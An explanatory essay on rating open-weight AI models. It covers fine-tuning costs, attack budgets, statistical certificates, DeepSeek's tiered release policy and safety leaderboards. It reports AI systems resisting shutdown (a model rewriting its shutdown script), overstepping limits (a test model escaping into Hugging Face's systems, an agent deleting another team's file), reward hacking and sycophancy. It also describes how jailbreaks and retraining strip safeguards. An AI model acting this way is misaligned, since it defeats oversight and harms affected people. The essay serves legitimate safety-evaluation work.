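# Can third-party ratings certify that a reused AI model lacks a dangerous capability?

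## Reused models, fine-tuning and what a rating is about

A third-party safety rating is a published judgement, by someone other than the developer, of how dangerous an AI model is or could become. When a company runs its model only on its own servers, the rating's scope is fairly clear because the company decides which version people use and answers for that version. Open-weight models are harder to rate because anyone can download one, change it and share the changed copy, while the rating covers the file the developer first published.

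### Weights and open-weight models

A language model is stored and shared as a large file of weights, which Willison (2026), a programmer who runs such models on a laptop, describes as "a bunch of floating point numbers". The weights set how strongly each part of a neural network acts on the next. Training adjusts them little by little, over trillions of words of text, until the network is good at predicting what comes next. No entry in the file corresponds to "knows chemistry", so finding out what a model can do mostly requires running it.

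Users of a closed model send text to a company's servers and get text back, while the weights stay with the company. Anyone can download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. People often call these models "open source", which Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, calls an imprecise shorthand because the developers usually keep their training data and code private. None of the sixteen notable open releases in Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) comes with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. An outside assessor can therefore examine the finished weights as closely as they like, but will seldom know what data and code produced them.

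### How people reuse a model

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, in August 2026. A developer downloads it from Hugging Face, which has been the main site for sharing open-weight models since 2019, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence*. At two bytes per weight, the file takes up 54 gigabytes. The developer may compress it by storing each weight less precisely, at four bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file to about 13.5 gigabytes, small enough for a good laptop. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on, say, a hospital's letters. They may merge it with somebody else's version by averaging the two sets of weights. They may also give it tools, such as a web browser or permission to run code, through surrounding software called a harness. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge doctoral student whom Hall interviewed, thinks much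 of the danger lies in the harness. The developer then uploads the result under a new name, and the next person builds on that version.

A derivative is a model made from another by further training, merging, compression or editing of its weights. Some derivatives come from the original developer. Qwen's page on Hugging Face, for example, lists compressed copies beside the originals. Others come from repackaging specialists such as Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune builds. Unsloth is the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, according to Constellation Research, which quotes the site's summer report. Large companies also make derivatives. Most of the American open models above 100 billion weights released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* from the Chinese financial news site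 华尔街见闻.

Qwen is the most reused model family. At the end of November 2026, Hugging Face put the number of its derivatives at more than 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). The August count was 151,448, which TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* contrasts with Alibaba's own claim of over 300,000. The total depends heavily on what is counted. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) counts models whose Hugging Face pages have a tag naming the parent model, but excludes copies with five downloads or fewer and copies that merely repackage the weights for home use. This method misses derivatives that lack the tag or never leave a company's own machines.

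For a rater, the pace of new derivatives matters more than the total. Constellation Research quotes summer figures from Hugging Face showing 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives a day, so within a week of publishing a rating, an assessor faces well over a thousand new ones. Most will matter little in ordinary use, since 华尔街见闻 reports that 1.5% of model pages across the whole site account for 99.2% of downloads. That is some comfort to a buyer but much less comfort about misuse, because someone who wants a dangerous version needs only one copy and can make it in private.

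### Kinds of fine-tuning and what they cost

Full fine-tuning lets every weight change. Standard training software uses about sixteen bytes of memory per weight, because it stores how each weight is changing as well as its value. A model with 27 billion weights therefore requires about 430 gigabytes, or at least six data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each.

Low-rank adaptation, usually shortened to LoRA, is far lighter. It freezes the original weights and trains a small correction that sits on top of them. If $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, the adapted table is

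$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and only $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns. With $d = 5{,}000$ and $r = 16$, the original table holds 25 million numbers and the correction 160,000, well under 1%. The correction, or adapter, is a small file that people can share by itself, and most Qwen derivatives are of this kind. One 80-gigabyte chip is enough for the 27-billion-weight model. As a rough sum, training on ten million tokens (word fragments, so perhaps seven million words) takes such a chip an hour or two, and at an assumed rent of three dollars an hour the bill stays under ten dollars. Collecting good examples, and the runs that go wrong, will usually cost more than the chip.

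Reinforcement learning trains a model on scores, whereas the other methods typically use examples to imitate. The model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge grades the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the high grades. This can change all the weights or only an adapter. Most of the cost comes from generating the attempts. Sixteen attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, at 5,000 tokens per attempt, make 800 million tokens. Generating them once costs about $3,500 at $4.40 per million tokens, the list price that 凤凰网 gives for the open model GLM-5.2, not counting the cost of updating the weights.

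All of this grows with the size of the model. According to 华尔街见闻, the largest Chinese open model released between January and July 2026 had 2.78 trillion weights, which at two bytes each fill about seventy such chips before any training starts. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, conclude that misuse through modification of the very largest models is mainly a concern with well-resourced actors. But they also point out that a capable team can strip the safeguards from a model once and upload the result, after which an ordinary user only has to download it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, find thousands of open-weight text models that people have already fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

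### Why nobody can recall a release

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the closed model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. If OpenAI deleted its own copy, every other copy would still work, and a corrected version would help only if people running the old one switched. So an assessor who finds a mistake in an open-weight model's rating can withdraw the rating, but people can keep using the model.

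### What openness is good for

Releasing model weights has large benefits, some of which bear directly on safety, and these count against developers keeping their weights private. Mozilla's examples include Māori speech models, which have almost no commercial market, and a cassava-disease detector that works offline on a farmer's phone. A hospital can run an open-weight model without sending patients' records anywhere. Researchers also rely heavily on open weights. 凤凰网 reports that at the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one.

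The benefit of open models that matters most for ratings is outside scrutiny. Assessors of a closed model usually have only black-box access, so they can send inputs and read outputs. With an open model, they can also inspect the network, retrain it and attack it with the same tools an attacker would use, all without anyone's permission. Others can then repeat the work to check it. Being able to modify the model puts a rating of the original file out of date, but it also allows a much more thorough rating.

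Open-weight models also help defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports that when Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

### Capability, tendency and safeguard

The refusal that hindered Hugging Face was a safeguard, and it didn't show whether the models could have done the analysis. People who discuss how "safe" a model is often confuse safeguards with capabilities, and both with a third thing.

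Suppose a publisher of history textbooks trains an open-weight model to answer only history questions. If a pupil asks it to balance the equation for burning propane, it declines. The model can still balance the equation, though, and someone who rewords the question or fine-tunes the model on a few dozen chemistry answers will get the correct result.

The model's capability is what it can do when someone makes it try. The trained refusal is a safeguard, and so is any outside filter the publisher adds to block messages about chemistry. The model's tendency is what it does by default. For instance, it might tell pupils that it has looked up a date when it has not. A model that knows no chemistry could still have this tendency to misbehave.

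The distinction matters because reuse affects safeguards, tendencies and capability differently. Safeguards are the most fragile. Whoever holds the weights can switch off an outside filter, and Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to undo safety training. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can also weaken refusals by accident. Tendencies can shift with new training or just new instructions. Removing a model's refusals does not add to its capability in a subject such as chemistry, but training it on chemistry textbooks may.

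A rating that confuses refusal with capability can be wrong in both directions. The history model might refuse 99% of chemistry questions and get an excellent grade, even though it could answer them correctly. A tiny model that answers every question incorrectly would get a terrible grade for refusal, even though nobody could learn any chemistry from it. Certifying that a reused model *lacks* a dangerous capability means making a claim about what it can do, and refusal rates are close to irrelevant to that claim.

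### Tests, ratings and certificates

A test is a procedure that produces a result. For example, an assessor gives a specific model file 200 written chemistry questions with specific instructions, and the model answers 31 correctly. A rating uses such results to place the model on a scale, beside other models or against a threshold ("chemistry: low"). A certificate is an assessor's statement that a named model meets a stated condition, which others may rely on. For the history model, the assessor might certify that this exact file cannot pass a school chemistry exam, even after retraining by someone with a stated attack budget (the money, computing power, data, skill and time that the assessor assumes an attacker has). Most people who rely on the certificate will never see the questions, so the assessor has to get both the result and the wording right.

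Several groups want statements of this kind. A company that builds on a derivative three steps removed from the original model knows little about what was changed along the way, and usually has no staff who could find out. Hugging Face hosts more than three million public models and cannot examine each in depth, yet it has to decide which ones to keep hosting. Regulators and developers often have to make decisions about open releases that they cannot reverse. Mozilla estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so a dangerous capability that appears in a closed model may soon be available to download. Tse and colleagues want outside audits and the most intensive testing for any open release that is more capable than the best closed models, and lighter checks for models well below that level.

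Their reasoning is based on marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. In Hall's article, Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the related argument that once capable models are free to download, restricting American developers is unlikely to keep comparable capabilities from malicious actors elsewhere. That argument is reasonable for any single release but weaker when applied to every release in turn, because, as Tse and colleagues note, small increases in risk can add up even when each looks acceptable.

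### Why a success proves more than a failure

If the history model balances the equations for propane and a dozen other fuels, and the assessor has ruled out lucky guesses and leaked answers, then the model has the capability. A model that fails on all of them may have learned no chemistry, but it may also have refused, misread the format, needed a calculator or a second attempt, or needed only a little more training to answer correctly.

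A model has a capability if at least one way of prompting, equipping or retraining it produces the performance, so a single success is enough to show that the capability exists. The model lacks the capability only if there is no such way, and a failed test rules out only the way the assessor tried. This limit follows from what it means to lack a capability and has little to do with the quality of the test.

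Tse and colleagues say that ordinary tests, which only send inputs and read outputs, give a lower bound on the worst a model could do, while attacks on the weights give tighter upper bounds. These attacks include adversarial fine-tuning, in which the evaluator retrains the model to find the most dangerous performance an attacker could get. The claim about upper bounds is too generous, because the best result an evaluator reaches by retraining is still a lower bound. It is much more informative than a plain test, but somebody with more money or a better idea might get further. To treat it as an upper bound, the assessor has to make assumptions about how much an attacker can spend and how well they will spend it.

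## Turning "lacks the capability" into a claim that can be tested

Suppose two assessors examine the same open-weight model to find out whether it can break into computer networks. The first sends it fifty requests, gets fifty refusals and concludes that it lacks the capability. The second fine-tunes it for a month, sees it break into two practice networks and concludes that it has the capability. Further tests would not settle the disagreement, because the first assessor was examining what the model does for someone who only types requests, and the second what it can do for someone who retrains it.

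The claim "this model lacks capability X" is false of nearly every model unless it limits how much retraining is allowed, because someone with enough data and computing power could overwrite the weights until they amounted to a different model of the same size. The capability also needs defining, since "breaking into networks" could mean guessing a home router's password or getting past a bank's defences. "This model" is unclear too when a developer publishes several compressed versions under one name. The assessor has to specify the retraining limit, the capability and the version before any test result can count for or against the claim.

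### The claim in symbols and in words

A testable claim names an exact weights file $w$, a task set $Q$, a success threshold $\tau$, an attack budget $B$, the permitted tools and data $D$, a confidence level $1-\alpha$ and a date $t$. Let $\mathcal{A}_t(B,D)$ stand for every publicly known way, at date $t$, of prompting, equipping or retraining the model that costs no more than $B$ and uses only $D$. For any such attack $a$, let $p_Q(a(w))$ be the share of tasks that the attacked model completes. The claim is then

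$$\max_{a \,\in\, \mathcal{A}_t(B,D)} p_Q\big(a(w)\big) < \tau \quad \text{with confidence } 1-\alpha.$$

The assessor claims, with the stated confidence, that as of this date nobody can get this exact file to complete the threshold share of these tasks within this budget and using only these tools and data.

### The file and its derivatives

An assessor can identify the tested file by its hash, a short string calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so anyone can check whether their download is the same file. Many buyers use a derivative, so their file won't match.

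A certificate with an attack budget can still cover some derivatives. Suppose it holds against any attacker who spends up to $17,000, and somebody spends $2,000 making a derivative with permitted tools and data. If an attacker then spends $15,000 on the derivative, the total spent on modifying the original is $17,000, which the certificate already covers. The derivative therefore inherits the certificate with a budget of $15,000. A $10 adapter would use almost none of the original budget, but a security company that spent $500,000 on retraining would exceed it, so its derivative would not inherit the certificate.

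A buyer can only do this sum if everyone along the chain has disclosed what they spent and which data they used. Merging models can also make the total misleading, because averaging two sets of weights costs very little, but the second set may contain training that someone else paid millions for. The assessor therefore has to say whether the permitted tools and data include other models. If they include every public model, an attacker could ignore the rated model and use a stronger one, and the assessor would learn nothing about the rated model. A sensible rule is that the rated model has to do the work itself.

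### The tasks

A task set should indicate whether a model could help someone cause a particular harm. Tse and colleagues recommend paying most attention to bottleneck capabilities, those that most directly determine whether someone can cause the harm. If criminals can already buy stolen passwords but struggle to move from one machine to the next inside a company, tasks about moving between machines are more informative than tasks about passwords. Choosing the right tasks takes someone who knows how attacks fail in practice. Easy questions about hacking would be quicker to assemble, but a model could answer them all and still be of no use to an attacker.

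The assessor also has to decide how many attempts to allow at each task, because an attacker who can see when an attempt has worked loses little by trying again. A model that completes a task 5% of the time on a single attempt will complete it at least once in ten independent attempts about 40% of the time, since $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$.

### Who the attacker is

Tse and colleagues wrote their framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, the company that makes the GLM models. They distinguish four tiers of actor:

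- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on ready-made bypass tools and published jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get round a refusal.
- Skilled developers have a single server and public tools for fine-tuning and editing models.
- Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build the agent software around it.
- Well-resourced actors have private data, and money and computing power comparable to those of a model developer.

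The framework doesn't assign dollar amounts to its tiers, so an assessor has to. At the rent of three dollars per chip-hour assumed earlier, a server with eight chips costs about $17,000 a month, which is a reasonable first estimate of a skilled developer's budget. The attacker OpenAI assumes, described in the section on retraining, is much better funded. Certifying a model against the top tier may be impossible, because someone with a model developer's resources could train a comparable model from scratch.

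Choosing a tier by who is most likely to misuse the model can underestimate the risk. Ordinary users vastly outnumber professional teams, but a certificate that holds only against ordinary users doesn't cover a dangerous version that a skilled developer makes and publishes. If the developer spends $17,000 on that version and 10,000 people download it, the cost comes to $1.70 each, and none of the 10,000 needs to know how to train a model. Tse and colleagues therefore consider the interaction between tiers more important than any single tier. Research cited in the framework found that use restrictions did not reliably survive when people uploaded derivatives, so licence terms offer little protection.

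Somebody who has built a powerful hacking model may keep it private, and ordinary users would have to rent hardware to run the largest models. Even so, the budget should match the most capable actor likely to publish a modified copy, which will usually mean at least the skilled developer.

### A cyber example

Suppose an assessor has to rate an invented open-weight model called Heron-27B, and fills in the claim as follows.

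| Piece of the claim | Choice for Heron-27B |
|---|---|
| Weights file | The original release, identified by its fingerprint |
| Task set | Practice networks of five computers; the model has to get in from outside and read a marked file on the innermost machine, within eight hours and without human help |
| Success threshold | 10% of networks |
| Attack budget | One skilled developer with one eight-chip server for a month, about $17,000 |
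| Tools and data | Standard security software and public data; no other model may do the work |
| Confidence level | 95% |
| Date | 1 December 2026 |

The assessor draws 60 networks at random from a large pool, retrains the model in several ways and tests each version. The best version gets into one network out of 60. That is a success rate of 1.7%, but the model may have been unlucky. To allow for luck, the assessor looks for the true success rate $p$ at which a result this low would come up only 5% of the time:

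$$(1-p)^{60} + 60\,p\,(1-p)^{59} = 0.05.$$

The first term is the chance of no successes, and the second is the chance of exactly one. The solution, about 7.7%, is below the threshold, so this version passes. With three successes, the observed rate would be only 5%, but the upper limit would be about 12.4%, and the assessor could not issue the certificate.

The number of tasks limits how low a success rate an assessor can certify. If the assessor had used 20 networks and the model had failed on every one, the upper limit would be about 14%, too high for a 10% threshold. A 1% threshold would take 299 networks without a single success, and realistic cyber tasks are expensive to build.

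The threshold should depend on how much an attacker loses when an attempt fails, so the 10% in the table may be too high for cyber attacks. An attacker who fails to get into one company's network can try the next, and a model that succeeds one time in ten would get into about ten of a hundred similar companies. In biology, a failed attempt may take months of laboratory work, so an attacker would need a much higher success rate.

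The 95% accounts only for chance in which networks came up, for the versions that the assessor built. It doesn't account for the possibility that a better attack fits the budget but nobody tried it. No formula covers that possibility, so the assessor should report it separately, as a judgement with reasons. Similarly, Tse and colleagues want estimates of an open-weight model's remaining risk to carry wider uncertainty than those for a model behind a company's own service, and want reports to show it, because people can undo an open-weight model's safeguards.

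The date matters because more attacks become affordable over time. If somebody publishes a cheaper training method next spring, or chip rents halve, $17,000 will pay for a stronger attack on the same file. A claim that is true as of 1 December may therefore be false as of 1 June.

### Absolute thresholds

The 10% in the example is an absolute threshold, a fixed level of performance that the assessor ties to some level of harm. For chemical and biological weapons, a common way to set one is to ask whether the model gives a novice real help. An assessor could give one group of untrained volunteers the model and a search engine, give another group only the search engine, and compare how far each gets on a harmless stand-in task. Such trials are slow, and someone still has to decide how much extra progress counts as real help. Once they have decided, the threshold stays the same even if another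 company releases a new model.

Tse and colleagues also start from absolute limits. They take over "red lines", which mark unacceptable outcomes, and "yellow lines", which give early warning, from the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0* that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. To decide how much safety margin an open release needs, they consider four dimensions together:

- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what oversight people run the model
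- the threat source, meaning who or what could cause the harm
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model makes possible without extra safeguards
- societal resilience, meaning how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm

A release crosses the threshold when the threat source, deployment environment and enabling capability together exceed what resilience can absorb. The recommended method is an overall judgement without units, so two careful assessors could reach different answers. Still, the dimensions fit the testable claim fairly well. The threat source sets the attack budget, the deployment environment affects the permitted tools, and the enabling capability determines the tasks. Resilience affects where the threshold should be but can't be found in the weights, so the same file could be acceptable in a country whose companies repair software flaws within days and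 unacceptable in one where repairs take a year.

The framework then sorts releases into three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for the original model and for versions that others might make from it, including malicious ones, and the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the risk is tolerable only with mitigations, so the developer restricts access or releases in stages. A model that crosses a red line falls in the red zone, and the developer suspends the release. If an assessor moves a model to the red zone after its release, only others, such as hosting sites and defenders, can still act. The green zone is the most demanding for an assessor because it depends on a claim about versions that do not yet exist, which a test of the original file alone cannot support.

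### Relative thresholds and DeepSeek's policy

A relative threshold compares the model with others. Instead of fixing $\tau$, the assessor sets it to the best score in a reference set $R_t$, the models available at date $t$:

$$\tau_t = \max_{m \,\in\, R_t} p_Q(m).$$

This comparison avoids the hardest question, how much capability is dangerous, and needs only tests that assessors already run. It is fair only if assessors put equal effort into testing every model. If they spend a month retraining the new model but test the reference models as downloaded, the new model will seem more dangerous relative to the others than it is. If they put more effort into the reference models, it will seem safer than it is.

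DeepSeek, one of the main Chinese developers of open-weight models, published a policy of this kind on 3 December 2026. It applies the policy to its own models, so the results are not third-party ratings, though an outside assessor could use the same method. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) describes the document as a 12-page summary of an internal framework. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (观察者网, 2026), which relies on copies saved by others, reports that the document was gone from the company's website the day after publication. It gives no reason for the removal, so the policy's status is uncertain.

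DeepSeek compares each new model with two reference sets, the strongest models that anyone can download and the world's leading models behind controlled services (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*). It makes these comparisons in four areas: cyber attacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. It assigns a separate tier in each area and ignores overall rankings, so a model that is mediocre on average can still get the strictest tier for cyber attacks.

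| Tier in a risk area | Position | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Routine evaluation |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models | Red-line analysis, strict mitigations, tests without service-level filters, consideration of staged release, and the ethics committee's approval |
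| L3 | Equal to or above the leading models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and the ethics committee's approval |

The red-line analysis reintroduces an absolute threshold. 观察者网 reports that DeepSeek takes its red lines from the Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory framework and considers the deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. So the relative comparison determines which models get the absolute check, which an L1 model does not need. 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) says that if DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability.

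*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that all models DeepSeek plans to publish, including those in L1, must be tested without the filters that protect its website and paid service. Downloaded models come without these filters, so a test with them on would not show how the downloaded model behaves. ChinaTechNews's *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) cites an evaluation by Concordia AI in which a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of cases without the filters and 12% with them. That result concerns a tendency, but filters can hide a capability in the same way.

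Switching off the filters is only an attacker's first step. The model's trained refusals remain in its weights, and the tests described in these press accounts do not include one in which DeepSeek retrains the model to remove them. The attack budget is therefore close to zero unless the red-line analysis raises it. An outside assessor who adopted the tiers would have to add an attack budget.

For L2 and above, DeepSeek's AI ethics committee must also approve publication of the weights. 刘 reports that the committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and that it invites outside experts when necessary. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek also separates the people who evaluate models from those who manage releases. These checks are useful, but the committee still consists mainly of employees of the company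 that wants to release the model. ChinaTechNews adds that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full safety-margin analyses. 程 reports that the company does promise to summarise its evaluation results and its reasons for release in each model card, the document that accompanies a published model. Outsiders could check those results by repeating the tests, but they would have to trust DeepSeek about the size of the safety margin.

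### How a rival's release can lower a model's tier

Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 40 out of 100 on a cyber test and the strongest closed model scores 70. A new DeepSeek model scores 55, which puts it in L2. Before the committee meets, a rival publishes an open-weight model that scores 60. DeepSeek's model is now in L1 for cyber attacks and no longer needs a red-line analysis or the committee's approval in that area, although its weights have not changed.

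The boundary between L2 and L3 can move in the same way. A model that scores 72 is in L3 while the best closed model scores 70, but falls to L2 when a company releases a closed model that scores 80. This change is harder to defend because the company can watch for misuse and cut off accounts, so its release does not make the same capability available to everyone. Being weaker than a closed model is therefore poor evidence that an open release would add little risk.

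Small increases in risk can add up under relative thresholds. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40, and four developers in turn publish open-weight models scoring 45, 50, 55 and 60. Each release raises the best available score by only five points, but together they raise it by 20. If a model scoring 60 lets novices break into company networks, the releases have led to a serious change that no single developer had to justify.

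L1 releases cannot cause this climb, because a model below the strongest open-weight one does not raise the maximum. Each step requires a release at L2 or above, or a release by a developer with no such policy. A developer that followed DeepSeek's rules would therefore have to do a red-line analysis before publishing the model that scores 60. The rules fail if a careless rival publishes a model that scores 65, because DeepSeek's next model can then score 62, well past the dangerous level, and still be in L1, which requires no red-line analysis.

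Those who favour judging releases by marginal risk can fairly reply that anyone who wants to break into a network can already download the model that scores 65, so withholding the one that scores 62 would protect hardly anybody and would deny it to defenders and researchers. But the weaker model may reach many more attackers if it runs on a laptop and the stronger one needs seventy data-centre chips. The two models may also respond differently to retraining. To show that the added risk is small, an assessor would have to compare the resources needed to reach the same dangerous performance with each model. Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

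The reply also works better for a model that trails the strongest one than for a model that moves slightly ahead of it. DeepSeek appears to recognise the problem, since 程 reports that it records both the marginal and the cumulative contribution to each harm. 程 does not mention any total at which releases would have to stop. One remedy is to compare every release with the open-weight models available at the start of the sequence. The fourth release then adds 20 points instead of five, and a rival's later release cannot reduce that number.

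A certificate that a model lacks a capability must rest on an absolute threshold, because even a frozen comparison cannot show that the capability is absent. An L1 result means that somebody has already published a stronger open-weight model, and both models may be dangerous. The assessor can still report the comparison alongside the certificate for whoever decides whether to release or host the model.

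## What published safety ratings of open-weight models measure

A company choosing an open-weight model is more likely to find a percentage on a public leaderboard than one of the rare claims about the model that specify a task set, a threshold and an attack budget. Two new leaderboards went online on 1 December 2026, and both mainly measure how well a model refuses.

### The chance that one attack works

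Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI models to find their weaknesses, publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has reports on 78 models. The company's own researchers write the 17 benchmarks, run new models on them, and keep the questions private so they stay out of training data. This makes a good score harder to fake, but outsiders can't check how good the questions are.

The company introduces the tracker as a test for "harmful capabilities", but its chemical and biological benchmarks, Chemical Misuse Safeguards and Biological Misuse Safeguards, measure how well a model's safeguards resist misuse. The testers send jailbreaks, in one message or over several, that ask for help with a weapon. The published score is the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards, so lower is better. OpenAI's closed model GPT-6.2 Astra scores 1.4% in chemistry and 2.9% in biology. Google's Gemini 4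 Neon, also closed, scores 5.7% and 6.2%.

Some of the attacks come from public competitions, in which people try to break models for prize money without knowing which model they are attacking. In the November 2026 competition, attacks succeeded least often against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% of attempts) and most often against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4%). Nvidia has released earlier Nemotron models with open weights, so this roughly compares a closed model with an open one. The rates measure only how often attacks succeeded, and don't indicate how much an attacker could do with the answers.

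An average success rate per attempt also hides differences between attackers. In November, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and got 157,308 breaks, or 2.8%. If every message had the same independent chance of success, a person who sent 100 messages would get at least one break about 94% of the time. The average participant sent more than 1,200 messages, yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, got a break. Many probably sent a few messages and left, while a skilled minority kept succeeding. An attacker as skilled as that minority would succeed much more often than 2.8% of the time.

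The tracker also has a score for reward hacking, which means cheating to complete a task. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file another team was using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Like the refusal scores, this score measures a tendency rather than a dangerous capability.

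Gray Swan describes its evaluations as independent and has published an independence policy, but it also sells its own products. The tracker's change log lists results for a version of Nemotron labeled "Cygnet", the name of the company's line of hardened models, so the company appears to rate its own work alongside that of others. That doesn't make the scores wrong, but a buyer should know about it.

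### Refusals balanced against helpfulness

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) is the launch article for the Safety Index, by a company that benchmarks AI models. The index combines five evaluations, four of them adapted from public ones and the fifth written by the company to test whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. A model that refused everything would get a perfect refusal score, so the index also includes harmless requests on the same subjects. If $R$ is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $C$ the share of harmless requests that it answers, a simple version of the score is

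$$S = wR + (1-w)C,$$

with $w$ above one half. The company describes its own formula as a "refusal-weighted mean", which may differ in detail from this one.

FORTRESS, one of the four public benchmarks, works on the same principle. Its maintainer, Scale Labs, pairs every adversarial request with a harmless counterpart, and a panel of language models grades the answers against criteria written for each request. OR-Bench, another of the four, uses harmless requests that sound sensitive, along with some toxic ones. In the version that Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* page describes, a program looks for refusal phrases in each answer but doesn't check whether the answer is right. A model that replied to every harmless question with nonsense would therefore get a perfect score for helpfulness.

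For its index, Artificial Analysis tests closed models through the developer's own service, so any filters there count towards the score, but it runs open-weight models on its own hardware without safety classifiers. The scores fairly represent what users of each kind of model would first encounter. They are a less fair comparison of the models themselves, because only the closed models' scores can include the effect of filters. The company says the test simulates a "motivated actor", but such a person would probably modify the weights if they had them.

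The company acknowledges that the index is narrow. It covers only harms nearly everyone condemns, leaves out manipulation and privacy for now, and is meant as a starting point for harder tests. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make AI models, helped write the list of risks behind it, and two dozen other organisations supported the work, including Hugging Face, Scale and Gray Swan. These partners also identified the harms the index starts with. The group probably knows what worries buyers, but some of its members sell models or security products.

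Other recent ratings also measure safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives the dollar cost of reliably getting a model to assist with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for less than $300, while the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. These figures are easy to compare with an attacker's budget, but they measure the cost of finding a jailbreak, and a model jailbroken for $300 might have no dangerous capability.

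### How a dangerous model can outrank a harmless one

A buyer is choosing between two hypothetical open-weight models, Kestrel and Wren. Kestrel is good at programming and refuses nearly every request to attack a network. Wren is a small model that attempts any request but performs badly on all of them. An assessor retrains both models and tests them on 60 of the practice networks from the cyber example in the previous section.

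| | Kestrel | Wren |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 96% | 0% |
| Harmless requests answered | 90% | 100% |
| Safety score, with two thirds of the weight on refusals | 94 | 33 |
| Practice networks broken into after retraining | 27 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

Kestrel leads the safety ranking by 61 points. But if the certificate requires a success rate below 10%, Wren passes, since the upper limit on its rate is about 5%, and Kestrel fails by a wide margin. Changing the weights in the formula hardly helps, because Kestrel stays ahead as long as refusals count for more than about 9% of the score.

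An attacker who downloads Kestrel can remove its refusals using methods described in the section on retraining. Its refusal score then drops to around Wren's, but Kestrel can still break into networks.

Safeguard ratings are still useful for some decisions. A company that puts a chatbot on its website controls the weights, and its customers can only send messages. Kestrel would be the better choice for that company because it would refuse most people who asked for something harmful. The score would be the wrong evidence for a hosting site deciding whether to offer Kestrel for download.

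Good refusals by other models also do little to contain a permissive model that anyone can download. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports on a refusal benchmark for biology and finds the strongest guardrails in a handful of very capable closed models. Someone those models refuse can use an open-weight model instead, and the help they get then depends on that model's capability.

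### Capability and refusal reported separately

SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, tested both capability and refusals in its 2026 evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which relies on TechCrunch's coverage, SaferAI found the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks and none of the biology tasks that could serve both research and weapons. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

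The refusal result alone shows only that GLM-5.2 is permissive, as Wren is. That permissiveness is worrying because of GLM-5.2's capability result. Because GLM-5.2 did not refuse any requests, the test also measures its capability more directly, although further training might still raise its score.

The evaluation is less informative about Claude, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task. The Next Web also doesn't explain how SaferAI could place GLM-5.2 a few months behind Claude in cyber tasks without a finished cyber benchmark for Claude. SaferAI may have used partial results or other tests. The reported comparison with GPT-5.5 doesn't have this problem.

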